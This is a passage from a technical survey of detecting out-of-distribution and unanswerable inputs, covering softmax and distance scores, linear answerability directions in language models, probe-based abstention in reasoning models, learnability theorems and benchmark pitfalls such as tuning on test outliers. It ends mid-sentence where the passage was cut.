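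The softmax score can also fail because of ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which can lower a classifier's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, such scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. On striped textures, the scores did about as well as guessing.

Modelling the ordinary data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either, because the best detector depends on where the outliers are, and the ordinary data doesn't contain that information. In a one-feature example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives the highest likelihood to inputs near 0, so a detector that uses it flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, with an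 AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left flags the largest values first and scores 0.921, the best possible for this pair. But if the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would score 0.079 and the perfect one would still score 0.855.

To test how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues also trained a linear head directly on the outliers it would have to detect, then tested it on new images from the same sets. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 backbone, the head's AUROC on new classes similar to ImageNet's stayed below 0.95. A head with several layers might use information that a linear one can't, so their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any method using those features is too strong. The test still shows that these features don't make the new classes easy to detect, even with flagged examples.

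The argument proves that the scores can fail, but not how often they will. The dog experiment is an extreme case, since a network needs to learn little about animals to separate only three classes. Li and colleagues say that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. OpenGAN-0 scored 0.980 on unseen datasets using features from a 200-class network, which also shows that such features can contain plenty of useful information, although the outliers in those datasets came from very different sources.

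Some of their examples are failures only if we want to detect every change of data source. They used the MultiNLI dataset to train a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95% of MultiNLI pairs, a detector using the model's uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its pairs have right answers, and a detector for unanswerable inputs should accept them.

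### Undefined inputs that look ordinary

Li and colleagues' objection is hard to avoid for the calculator, because being unfamiliar and having no answer are different properties. If people often type 84 ÷ 0 by mistake, and these inputs are among the unlabelled examples of ordinary use, they will be familiar even though they have no answer.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | 84 ÷ 7 | 84 ÷ 9,973 |
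| Has no answer | 84 ÷ 0 | Logarithm of 5 to base 0 |

A distance score tends to flag the inputs in the right-hand column. It catches the logarithm but also flags a valid division, and it misses 84 ÷ 0. Removing divisions by zero from the ordinary data may help, but only if the backbone's features then separate 84 ÷ 0 from valid problems such as 84 ÷ 7 and 6 + 0. The softmax and energy scores catch 84 ÷ 0 only if the network's output for it is uncertain.

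Artificial features have a related weakness. OpenGAN, VOS and DAL treat every generated or altered point as an outlier without checking whether a corresponding input would have an answer. A point close to the features of 84 ÷ 7 might correspond to the unanswerable 84 ÷ 0 or to the answerable 85 ÷ 7. In the second case, training on the point teaches the head to raise a false alarm.

These methods suit inputs that are both strange and unanswerable, such as random text typed into a calculator or a photo of an aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. A distance score is the simplest choice when no outliers are available. OpenGAN-0 may do better if developers have a few real outliers for choosing a checkpoint, and DAL is an option if they have a broad auxiliary dataset.

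For undefined inputs that look ordinary, the label has to come from a rule or a person. A program can take valid sums, replace the divisor with 0 or put a minus sign under the square root, and confirm that the result has no answer. It can produce any number of correctly labelled examples close to the ordinary data, which is where the 2022 preprint found outliers most useful. But the program covers only the kinds its developers thought of. A language model might suggest more, as one suggested names of outlier classes for CLIP. If neither supplies examples like 23 mod 0, and the features of such inputs look ordinary, the head has no example of that kind to learn from and a distance score has nothing unusual to measure.

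## Do detectors of unanswerable questions in language models generalise?

Detectors of unanswerable questions generalise only partly. A detector trained on one dataset often ranks questions from another fairly well, but the threshold chosen on the first dataset may reject most of the valid questions in the second. Results are weaker when questions are unanswerable for a reason the detector didn't see in training, though few studies test this directly. Good detection also doesn't ensure that the model declines to answer, since language models often answer questions that a simple probe of the model's activations can identify as unanswerable.

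Researchers studied this problem before the current chat models existed. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a small calibrator on questions from one new source to predict when a question-answering system would be wrong, then tested it on questions from other sources. In 2021, Sulem and colleagues took classifiers trained on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and tested them on other data. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues added an "I know" head to a language model to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The calibrator and the "I know" head learn from the model's own right and wrong answers, as ConfidNet does for image classifiers. Most newer detectors instead learn from questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

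### One direction in place of a trained classifier

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built detectors from each of four datasets and tested them on all four. They used two open chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each input is a passage and a question, and the detector has to flag questions that the passage doesn't answer.

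| Dataset | Questions | Unanswerable examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | Plausible questions that the paragraph doesn't answer |
| RepLiQA | Questions about new documents on topics not found on the web | Questions that the document doesn't answer |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real users' questions | A similar paragraph from the same article replaces the right one |
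| MuSiQue | Questions that require several facts | Similar paragraphs replace one or more of those needed |

Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable. The researchers used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the training examples and record its activations at every layer, at the few positions between the end of the question and the start of the answer.
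2. For each layer and position, subtract the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The difference is a candidate direction.
3. Add each candidate to the model's activations on validation questions and measure how likely the model then is to begin its reply with "un". The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacks the answer.
4. Keep the candidate that makes this reply most likely, and scale it to length 1.
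5. Score a new question by multiplying its activations by the direction, feature by feature, and adding the results. Flag the question if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the validation examples.

The selected layers were near the middle of each model. The main comparison was with a logistic regression classifier, the kind of linear head discussed earlier. Both detectors compute a weighted sum of activations, so they differ in how their weights are chosen.

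When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier detected 87.0% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 86.4% for Gemma. The direction detected 83.6% for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. On unseen datasets, the classifier's detection rate dropped by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%.

Those two drops are in recall on unanswerable questions, which ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The table shows the direction's results with Llama, first with the original threshold and then with one chosen on the test dataset's own validation examples. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions caught, then the share of answerable questions wrongly flagged.

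| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 80.3% / 14.8% | Not needed |
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5% / 7.1% | 92.0% / 9.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% / 83.6% | 76.7% / 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% / 0.4% | 78.1% / 13.0% |
| NQ | MuSiQue | 96.0% / 71.8% | 95.8% / 70.7% |

Transfer from SQuAD 2.0 to RepLiQA worked well. On MuSiQue, however, the SQuAD 2.0 direction had a recall of 97.9% only because it flagged nearly everything, including 83.6% of the answerable questions. The MuSiQue direction flagged almost nothing on SQuAD 2.0. Averaging recall across these cases partly hides the second failure, because the first raises the average.

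Macro F1 accounts for false alarms because it averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over answerable and unanswerable questions. A detector that flags every question as unanswerable scores only 33% on these balanced test sets. Averaged over the 12 pairings with an unseen dataset, the direction's macro F1 fell from 83.7% to 69.0% for Llama and from 82.4% to 72.6% for Gemma. The direction scored higher than the classifier on three of the four test datasets, by averages of 1.8 to 11.9 points, but scored 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

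New thresholds raised the direction's average on unseen datasets to about 80% for Llama and 79% for Gemma. So in most pairings the direction still separated the two groups, and only the threshold was wrong. The exception in the table is NQ to MuSiQue, where a new threshold hardly helped.

Choosing that threshold takes labelled examples from the new dataset, so its questions are no longer entirely unseen. Lavi and colleagues also didn't adjust the classifier's threshold in the same way. With its new thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 pairings for Llama and 10 for Gemma. With the original thresholds, which make the comparison fairer, it was significantly more accurate in seven pairings for each model.

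Some apparent errors came from the datasets. The researchers inspected 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD 2.0 and NQ and attributed 53 of the errors to the direction. Another 26 questions had wrong labels. For example, NQ marks "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable, although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine.

### Why fitting less may transfer better

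Suppose two features separate answerable from unanswerable questions in a training dataset. The first reflects whether the passage contains the answer. Its average is 2 higher for unanswerable questions, but its standard deviation within each group is also 2. The second reflects a quirk in how the researchers built the dataset. Its average differs by only 0.4, but its standard deviation within each group is 0.1, so it separates the groups almost perfectly.

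The difference in means gives the two features weights of 2 and 0.4. The linear classifier that best separates the training data divides each difference by the feature's variance, so its weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.4/0.01 = 40. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the AUROCs are as follows.

| Detector | Weights | Training dataset | New dataset without the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
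| Difference in means | 2 and 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Best-fitting classifier | 0.5 and 40 | 0.998 | 0.57 |

The classifier does much better on the training dataset because it relies on the quirk, and without the quirk it is close to guessing. The real classifiers could easily have done the same, since Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features at each position and each classifier trained on only 2,000 examples.

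A direction found by averaging would also reflect a quirk if the quirk had the larger difference in means. The third step may guard against this, since a direction that reflects only a quirk should have little effect on whether the model writes "unanswerable". The direction is still a combination of the training examples' features, so the span argument also applies to it.

The number of fitted weights may not fully explain the difference between the two detectors. Slobodkin and colleagues, who introduced the classifier in 2023, trained it on the model's last layer, while the direction uses a middle layer. If Lavi and colleagues also trained their classifier on the last layer, it may sometimes do worse because that layer's features transfer less well.

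A probe on a single feature of a sparse autoencoder has even fewer parameters to fit. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2. They searched for single features that predict answerability on 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples, fitted only a scale and a bias for each, and then tested them on other datasets. They compared these features with a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations.

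Fitting only two numbers leaves little room for overfitting, but choosing one feature from 131,000 is also a form of fitting. Luck alone wouldn't produce a convincing feature, because the best of 131,000 independent features unrelated to answerability would classify only about 55% of the 2,000 examples correctly. But the search can easily pick a feature that tracks a real quirk of SQuAD 2.0. Lavi and colleagues describe the approach as effective on its training dataset but inconsistent on others, so fitting fewer numbers doesn't guarantee better transfer.

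### A new source or a new reason

In all four datasets that Lavi and colleagues used for training, a question is unanswerable because the passage lacks the answer. Transfer between these datasets therefore tests whether a direction works on questions from a new source, but not whether it works on questions that are unanswerable for a different reason. They also tested the same directions on two datasets where questions are unanswerable for other reasons. SelfAware includes questions that are subjective or philosophical or that science hasn't settled. CREPE contains questions from online forums that rest on false assumptions.

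| Test dataset | F1 with original threshold | F1 with new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46.0–56.7% | 71.3–78.7% |
| CREPE | 35.6–46.0% | 59.1–61.9% |

The ranges cover directions from the four training datasets. These directions transferred fairly well to SelfAware once the threshold had changed, but still transferred poorly to false assumptions. A passage that lacks an answer and a question that assumes something untrue may have little in common in the model's activations.

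### Distance from answerable questions

Developers can also try to build a detector without unanswerable examples. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, scores each prompt by how far its activations lie from the average for answerable prompts of the same type. The method averages the last layer's activations over all the words in a prompt, subtracts the average over all prompts in the experiment, and measures the angle between the result and the answerable average. The score is similar to the distance scores used for image classifiers, and the model doesn't have to generate an answer first.

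The test prompts come in matched pairs that differ in one element. In one pair, the first question is about the next prime number after 29, and the second is about the next prime after the largest prime. In another, the first question is what Python returns for the maximum of a list of numbers, and the second is what it returns for the maximum of an empty list. Matching removes differences in topic and length that a detector could use as shortcuts.

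The table gives AUROC across three models with seven or eight billion parameters. One comparison method searches the model's reply for words such as "undefined". The other generates five replies and measures how much they disagree.

| Prompts | Pairs | Distance | Words in the reply | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.30–0.62 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.37–0.50 |
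| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.00–0.47 |

Measuring disagreement between answers worked badly on mathematics because the models often gave the same wrong answer five times. The distance score beat both other methods on mathematics. On code, one model, Qwen 2.5, often named the right error in its reply, so searching for words worked slightly better than the distance score.

The distance score failed on factual questions, even though its AUROC of about 0.7 was above chance. With ten pairs, each answerable prompt seems to make up a tenth of the average it is compared with, so it appears closer than a new prompt would. Du also ran a significance test that corrects for this by recalculating the average after shuffling the labels. For factual questions, shuffled labels produced a gap at least as large as the real one 36% to 57% of the time. Asking for the capital of France in 2050 apparently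 moves the activations no further than an ordinary factual question does. The gap was highly significant for mathematics in all three models, but for code it was significant only in Qwen.

Even the result for mathematics may partly reflect odd wording. Some of the questions labelled unanswerable have answers, such as 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. That was one of 19 of the 50 questions whose activations were closer to the average factual prompt than to the average mathematical one in all three models. Most of the others concern things that don't exist, such as the largest prime or the last Fibonacci number, but these phrases are also unusual. Du acknowledges that unusual wording could explain the distances. The gap was also largest in layers 2 to 5, and early layers tend to reflect words more than meaning.

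The method computes the score using prompts known to be answerable, without any unanswerable examples. However, Du used labelled unanswerable prompts to set the threshold for the paper's F1 results, so the threshold problem remains.

### Sixteen kinds of undefined mathematics

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, built a larger set of matched pairs that excludes questions like the one about Jupiter's moons. It has 16 categories of undefined mathematics with 50 pairs each. In each pair, the unanswerable question breaks a mathematical rule and the answerable one uses the same operation. A second set covers eight kinds of Python error, with 100 pairs each. In both sets, a prompt's length gives almost no information about whether it has an answer.

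Their probe also uses a difference in means, but first removes the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most. Those directions mainly reflect topic and wording. For example, if prompts vary greatly along a feature for "about matrices" and only slightly along one for "has no value", removing the first makes a difference in the second easier to detect. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this step raised the average AUROC from 0.907 to 0.939. The step matters mainly for very simple probes, since a more flexible linear classifier did about as well without it in a smaller test.

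Scores differ greatly between categories, which the global score does not show. The table gives results for seven of the 16 categories, from a set of eight models that overlaps with the main 11.

| Category | Example | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 | 1.00 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Remainder after dividing by zero | 23 mod 0 | 1.00 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 | 0.970–1.000 |
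| Logarithm with an invalid base | log base 0 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.930–1.000 |
| Inverse trigonometric function out of range | arcsin(2) | 0.89 | 0.746–0.990 |
| Undefined trigonometric function | tan(π/2) | 0.77 | 0.674–0.870 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | Rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 | 0.552–0.958 |

The differences may arise because the problem is visible in some questions but takes a calculation to find in others. The zero after the division sign shows that 84 ÷ 0 has no answer, but the model has to compute 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 to find that the matrix has no inverse.

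The probe easily detected all four of the calculator's invalid inputs, including 23 mod 0. These features therefore contain the information a head needs. But the probe had trained on examples from the whole dataset, so its scores measure how well it handles new questions of kinds it has already seen. Du and Hu don't report results with a category left out of training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a probe trained on division by zero would catch √−9.

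They report that AUROC was on average 0.080 lower when detectors were tested across some division of the data rather than within it, with a largest drop of 0.207 over 22 comparisons. They don't define the division, but 22 comparisons would fit 11 models, each with one detector trained on mathematics and tested on code, and another trained on code and tested on mathematics. If so, the average AUROC on the unseen subject was about 0.86. That would be substantial transfer, though not all of it would be to new kinds of unanswerable question, since the Python errors include mathematical ones such as 1 / 0 and the square root of −1.

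The scoring could also hide some failures. Du and Hu use a version of AUROC that treats a reversed ranking as a correct one, so a score of 0.1 becomes 0.9. This matters little when the training and test questions are of the same kinds, but rankings can reverse on unseen kinds, as they did with Kong and Ramanan's pixel classifiers. It isn't clear whether the transfer figures were calculated the same way.

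In a separate test with eight models, directions from the mathematics set had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.90 on questions with false premises, such as why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen. The directions therefore transferred well to a very different kind of question in the best models, but did little better than guessing in the worst.

Labels for unanswerable questions were important here. Du and Hu tried four ways to find the direction without them, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.675.

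### Recognising a problem and declining to answer

A language model may answer 84 ÷ 0 because nothing in its activations distinguishes the question from a valid one, in which case a better detector can help. It may also answer even though its activations contain a clear signal that the question is unanswerable. Developers then need a way to use that signal to stop the answer. "Recognition" here means only that a probe can detect the signal, not that the model is aware of anything.

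Du and Hu found many examples of the second failure. They sorted replies to impossible questions by whether the model acknowledged the problem or answered anyway. Of 386 usable replies from four models in mathematics and code, 202 (52%) were ordinary answers. One model gave 0 for cot(−540°), which is undefined.

For Qwen3-8B, the probe separated valid from impossible mathematics with an AUROC of 0.992, yet the model answered 24 of 48 impossible questions. If the probe had performed at chance on the half that the model answered, its AUROC could have been at most 0.75. So unless those 48 questions were unrepresentative, the probe must have detected most of the impossible questions that Qwen3-8B answered.

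Du and Hu suggest that training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't connect to this signal. They computed a "safety refusal" direction from harmful and harmless prompts and compared it with the direction for impossible questions. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.087 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This is unsurprising, since a model can call 84 ÷ 0 undefined without treating it as dangerous. A more relevant comparison used the direction separating impossible questions that the model acknowledged as impossible from those it answered. Its average cosine with the direction for impossible questions was about 0.4, so recognising that a question was impossible was partly connected to saying so.

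Changing the activations gives stronger evidence of a connection. When Du and Hu added the impossibility direction to Mistral-7B's activations, the model began to call some valid questions impossible. When they subtracted it, the model answered some questions it had previously acknowledged were impossible. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. The other three models responded less consistently, and strong changes often produced repetitive or meaningless text. In mathematics, Qwen3-14B responded only weakly to either adding or subtracting the direction.

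Lavi and colleagues found something similar with missing answers. At the highest strength they tested, adding their direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. To make the models abstain selectively, developers would have to stop adding the direction to every input and use a detector. When the detector flags a question, they could either add the direction or simply withhold the answer.

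### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice a flaw in the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five of them on SUM, a set of mathematics problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting key information. The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved, but the best of them did so on only 54.2% of the unanswerable problems.

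The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information, such as a handling charge that was not in the question. Others kept returning to the same difficulty until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model generates).

The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an answer, to see whether the models had already found the problem. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it replied "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. When the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. This is weaker evidence, because by asking that, the researchers had already told the models that there was no answer.

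Liu and colleagues found further evidence by training linear probes on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy increased as the reasoning went on and was above 80% for most models by the end. The probes still made errors, so some of the models' failures may still be failures of detection.

The researchers then used the probe to intervene when it gave a high enough probability that a problem was unanswerable. They added an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on missing information, and made the model finish early. The table shows the results on SUM's test set.

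| Model | Abstained before | Abstained after | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The models abstained far more often, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. These are fairly small open models, so larger current models may abstain at different rates.

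In a further test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the probe only to end the reasoning early raised abstention from 16.9% to 26.1%, but invented answers also became more common. Abstention was 43.3% with the instruction alone and 60.9% with both. The probe was the same each time, so the differences came from what happened after it flagged a problem.

The intervention also worked on UMWP, a second set of math word problems. Abstention rose from 30.7% to 54.7% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 82.3% to 92.7% for Qwen3-14B, again with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. The researchers appear to have used the probes they trained on SUM, which would make this a successful transfer to a new source. But both datasets contain math problems, so the result is little indication of how well the probes would work on false premises or questions about the future.

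## How can one tell beforehand whether a detector will catch unseen cases?

Developers can estimate how often a detector will fail on unseen kinds of input by testing it on whole kinds that they kept out of training. The quality of that estimate depends mainly on how many kinds they test and how they chose them, and extra examples of the same kinds add little. Nobody can prove that a detector will catch every unseen kind without assuming something about those inputs.

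### What a method can learn from ordinary data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a training method can guarantee good detection. In their set-up, the method trains only on labelled ordinary examples. It then receives a mixture of ordinary examples and outliers, with outliers making up anywhere from zero to almost 100%.

Learnability is defined for a set of possible situations, each with one distribution of ordinary inputs and one of outliers, and a set of detectors that a learning method can choose from. Detection is learnable if a method's average loss approaches that of the best available detector as the number of training examples grows. The same method must achieve this in every situation, at a rate we can state in advance.

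A detector head usually has some flagged examples too. But they come from seen kinds, so they help with an unseen kind only if it is related to a seen one.

The first obstacle is overlap between ordinary inputs and outliers. Suppose ordinary inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and outliers lie evenly between 8 and 18. A fifth of each group falls between 8 and 10, where nothing distinguishes them. The best detector accepts everything in that range if one input in ten is an outlier, and flags everything there if nine in ten are. In both cases it gets 2% of all inputs wrong.

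The ordinary training examples look the same in both cases, so the method must make the same choice in both. Whatever share of the overlap it flags, its two error rates add up to 20%, so at least one of them is 10% or more. Adding more ordinary examples can't reduce this total. Fang and colleagues prove that any such overlap makes detection unlearnable if the available detectors include some that make almost no errors on ordinary inputs and others that miss almost no outliers.

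Switching to AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers, doesn't avoid the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Suppose the outliers might instead lie between −8 and 2. The best possible AUROC is 0.98 for either group of outliers alone, but reaching it requires ranking inputs near 10 low for one group and inputs near 0 low for the other. No single ranking averages more than 0.96 over the two groups, and one can't tell from ordinary examples which group to expect.

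Even when ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap, a detector may not learn to tell them apart. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, except that one value never occurs, and every outlier has that value. A perfect detector exists, since it only has to flag one number. But after a million ordinary examples, infinitely many numbers still haven't appeared, and any of them could be the missing one. A detector that flagged them all would reject nearly every new ordinary input. Similarly, if neither 0 nor 9,973 occurs as a divisor in the calculator's training sums, their absence doesn't show which one is invalid.

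Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this obstacle remains even if the method can choose from all possible detectors. For any method, there is a situation without overlap in which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of outliers. If α is 10%, this minimum is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%. Assuming no overlap therefore guarantees an improvement of at most one percentage point over that detector.

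### Cases in which learning is possible

Detection is learnable if valid and invalid inputs don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is large enough. Suppose a calculator takes only divisions of one digit by another. Ten of the 100 possible inputs divide by zero. A detector can accept the divisions in its training set and flag all others. If the 90 valid divisions are equally likely, then after 500 training examples this rule wrongly flags about 0.4% of valid inputs on average, and it catches all ten invalid ones without having trained on any.

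This works because the examples can cover the whole list. The number of possible 32 × 32 colour images is also finite, but it has about 7,400 digits, so no training set could cover them.

Garov and Chaudhuri examine which other assumptions are enough. The last column of the table shows whether we can say in advance how many ordinary examples the method needs.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
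|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Outliers are more than a known distance from all ordinary inputs | Yes | If ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs form a convex region | Only with a single feature | Only with a single feature |
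| The same, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

Under the distance assumption, a detector can accept only inputs within the known distance of a training example. It then never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly flags fewer ordinary inputs as the training set grows. But the training set may have to be very large. If ordinary inputs fill a cube with sides of 10 and the known distance is 1, covering the cube takes at least 5ᵈ examples for d features, or almost ten million for ten features.

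A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A detector for such a region can accept everything that lies between its training examples. The density condition rules out cases where most ordinary inputs lie exactly on the region's edge, which a finite sample can't fill in.

The calculator's raw inputs satisfy neither the distance assumption nor convexity. If divisors can be decimals, valid ones such as 0.001 can be arbitrarily close to 0. Convexity fails because 84 ÷ 1 and 84 ÷ −1 are both valid, but 84 ÷ 0, halfway between them, is not. A backbone might compute features that better separate valid from invalid inputs, but developers would have to test whether it does.

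These theorems concern the worst case in a set of situations, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that different applications need different detectors. They find that detection can be learnable when outliers differ clearly from ordinary images in both content and style, but they don't establish when it is feasible for outliers that resemble ordinary inputs.

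### A guarantee that starts at a distance

Some guarantees apply to a specific network. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, repair the fault that Hein and colleagues had proved in ReLU networks, whose confidence grows far from the training data. Their method, CCU, fits one density to the ordinary images and another to a large auxiliary set of web images. Each density is a mixture of 100 bell curves. For M classes, the final probability of class y is

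w × (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − w) × 1/M,

where w is the ordinary density divided by the sum of the two densities, if both groups get equal weight. The curves for web images are wider than those for ordinary images. Far from the data, the ordinary density therefore shrinks much faster, w approaches 0 and every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

In a simplified case with one feature, suppose the ordinary and web densities are both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. There are ten classes, and the classifier always gives one of them a probability of 1.

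| Distance from the centre | Weight w | Final probability of that class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

Meinke and Hein derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class can get a confidence above (1 + ε)/M, for any ε we choose. They also bound the confidence throughout a region around a given input.

To test the second guarantee, they took 200 noise images and found the largest region around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1/M. They then searched these regions for images that would fool other detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the search always found an image on which a network trained with outlier exposure was more confident than on the median ordinary photograph. The search could not succeed against CCU, because they had chosen regions where CCU's confidence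 is provably low. The test shows that outlier exposure offers no such guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often either method would fail in practice.

The guarantee doesn't cover an undefined input that resembles ordinary ones. If the features of √−9 put it at a distance of 0.5 in the table, its top probability is 0.68, almost as high as at the centre, and the guarantee would begin only much further out. Results on similar images fit this. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, CCU's AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.816 for outlier exposure and 0.786 for the plain softmax score.

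DAL's bound on the network's risk also depends on how far the unseen inputs are from the auxiliary outliers. Developers who don't know that distance beforehand have to rely on tests.

### Three datasets instead of two

A test can easily overstate how well a detector works if its outliers come from the dataset used in training. The three-dataset protocol of Shafaei and colleagues prevents this by taking the test outliers from a different dataset. Any classifier the detector needs is trained on ordinary images alone. A separate set of ordinary images and one outlier dataset are then used to train the detector or choose its threshold.

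When a detector thresholds the highest softmax probability, outlier examples help set only the threshold. They help set every weight in a binary classifier's network, so the classifier has far more room to learn features peculiar to one outlier dataset.

In a conventional test on 46 pairs of datasets, the binary classifier looked like an excellent choice. With a third dataset, its accuracy fell to 68% and it did worse than ODIN on large images. Some comparisons came out the same under both protocols. For example, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training image beat both the softmax threshold and an ensemble of five networks.

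Under the new protocol, no single method was best on all data. Nearest-neighbour distance matched or beat the other methods on small, simple images, but its accuracy fell close to chance on larger ones. ODIN and the softmax threshold both worked better with a VGG-16 backbone than with ResNet-50, even though ResNet networks were better at classifying images. Developers therefore can't choose a backbone for detection by its classification accuracy alone.

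### Tuning on the test outliers

Even a detector with few settings can score too well if researchers tune those settings on outliers from the test dataset. ODIN, for example, divides the classifier's scores by a constant and slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) points out that, for every pair of datasets, ODIN's developers chose the constant and the size of the alteration using part of the same outlier dataset they tested on. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance was tuned similarly, though its developers also proposed tuning on artificially altered ordinary images.

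Suppose a detector has two possible settings, A and B, with the following AUROCs.

| | House numbers | Scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Setting B | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.875 |
| Best setting for each dataset | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.940 |

The reported score is 0.940 when the detector is tuned separately for each dataset. But a deployed detector has to use one setting, chosen before anyone knows which outliers will arrive, and neither setting averages more than 0.875.

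Meinke and Hein tuned every method once, on web images, then tested it on other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the Mahalanobis detector scored below the plain softmax baseline on five of six outlier sets and did worse than its developers had reported. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because Meinke and Hein also used a simpler version of the detector that uses only the last layer. They found that its results on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on one setting, the size of the alteration to each image. ODIN beat the baseline on all six sets, but by at most 0.02.

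Techapanurak and colleagues avoid these settings. Their network's new final layer gives each class a direction in feature space, and the detector flags an input if its features don't point close to any of these directions. The new layer slightly reduced classification accuracy, for example from 81.0% to 78.5% for one network on CIFAR-100, so they suggest keeping a standard network for classification if that loss matters. They report much better results than ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector under the three-dataset protocol. However, a detector without settings still needs a threshold. Researchers who try many designs and publish the one that does best on the test outliers have also tuned on those outliers.

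They also found a two-pixel-wide black frame around the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images that many studies used as outliers. The ordinary images had no frame, so a detector could score well by recognising it. The frame didn't affect their own conclusions, but an average benchmark score would not have revealed it.

### A procedure for testing on unseen kinds

Developers can combine these precautions in one procedure:

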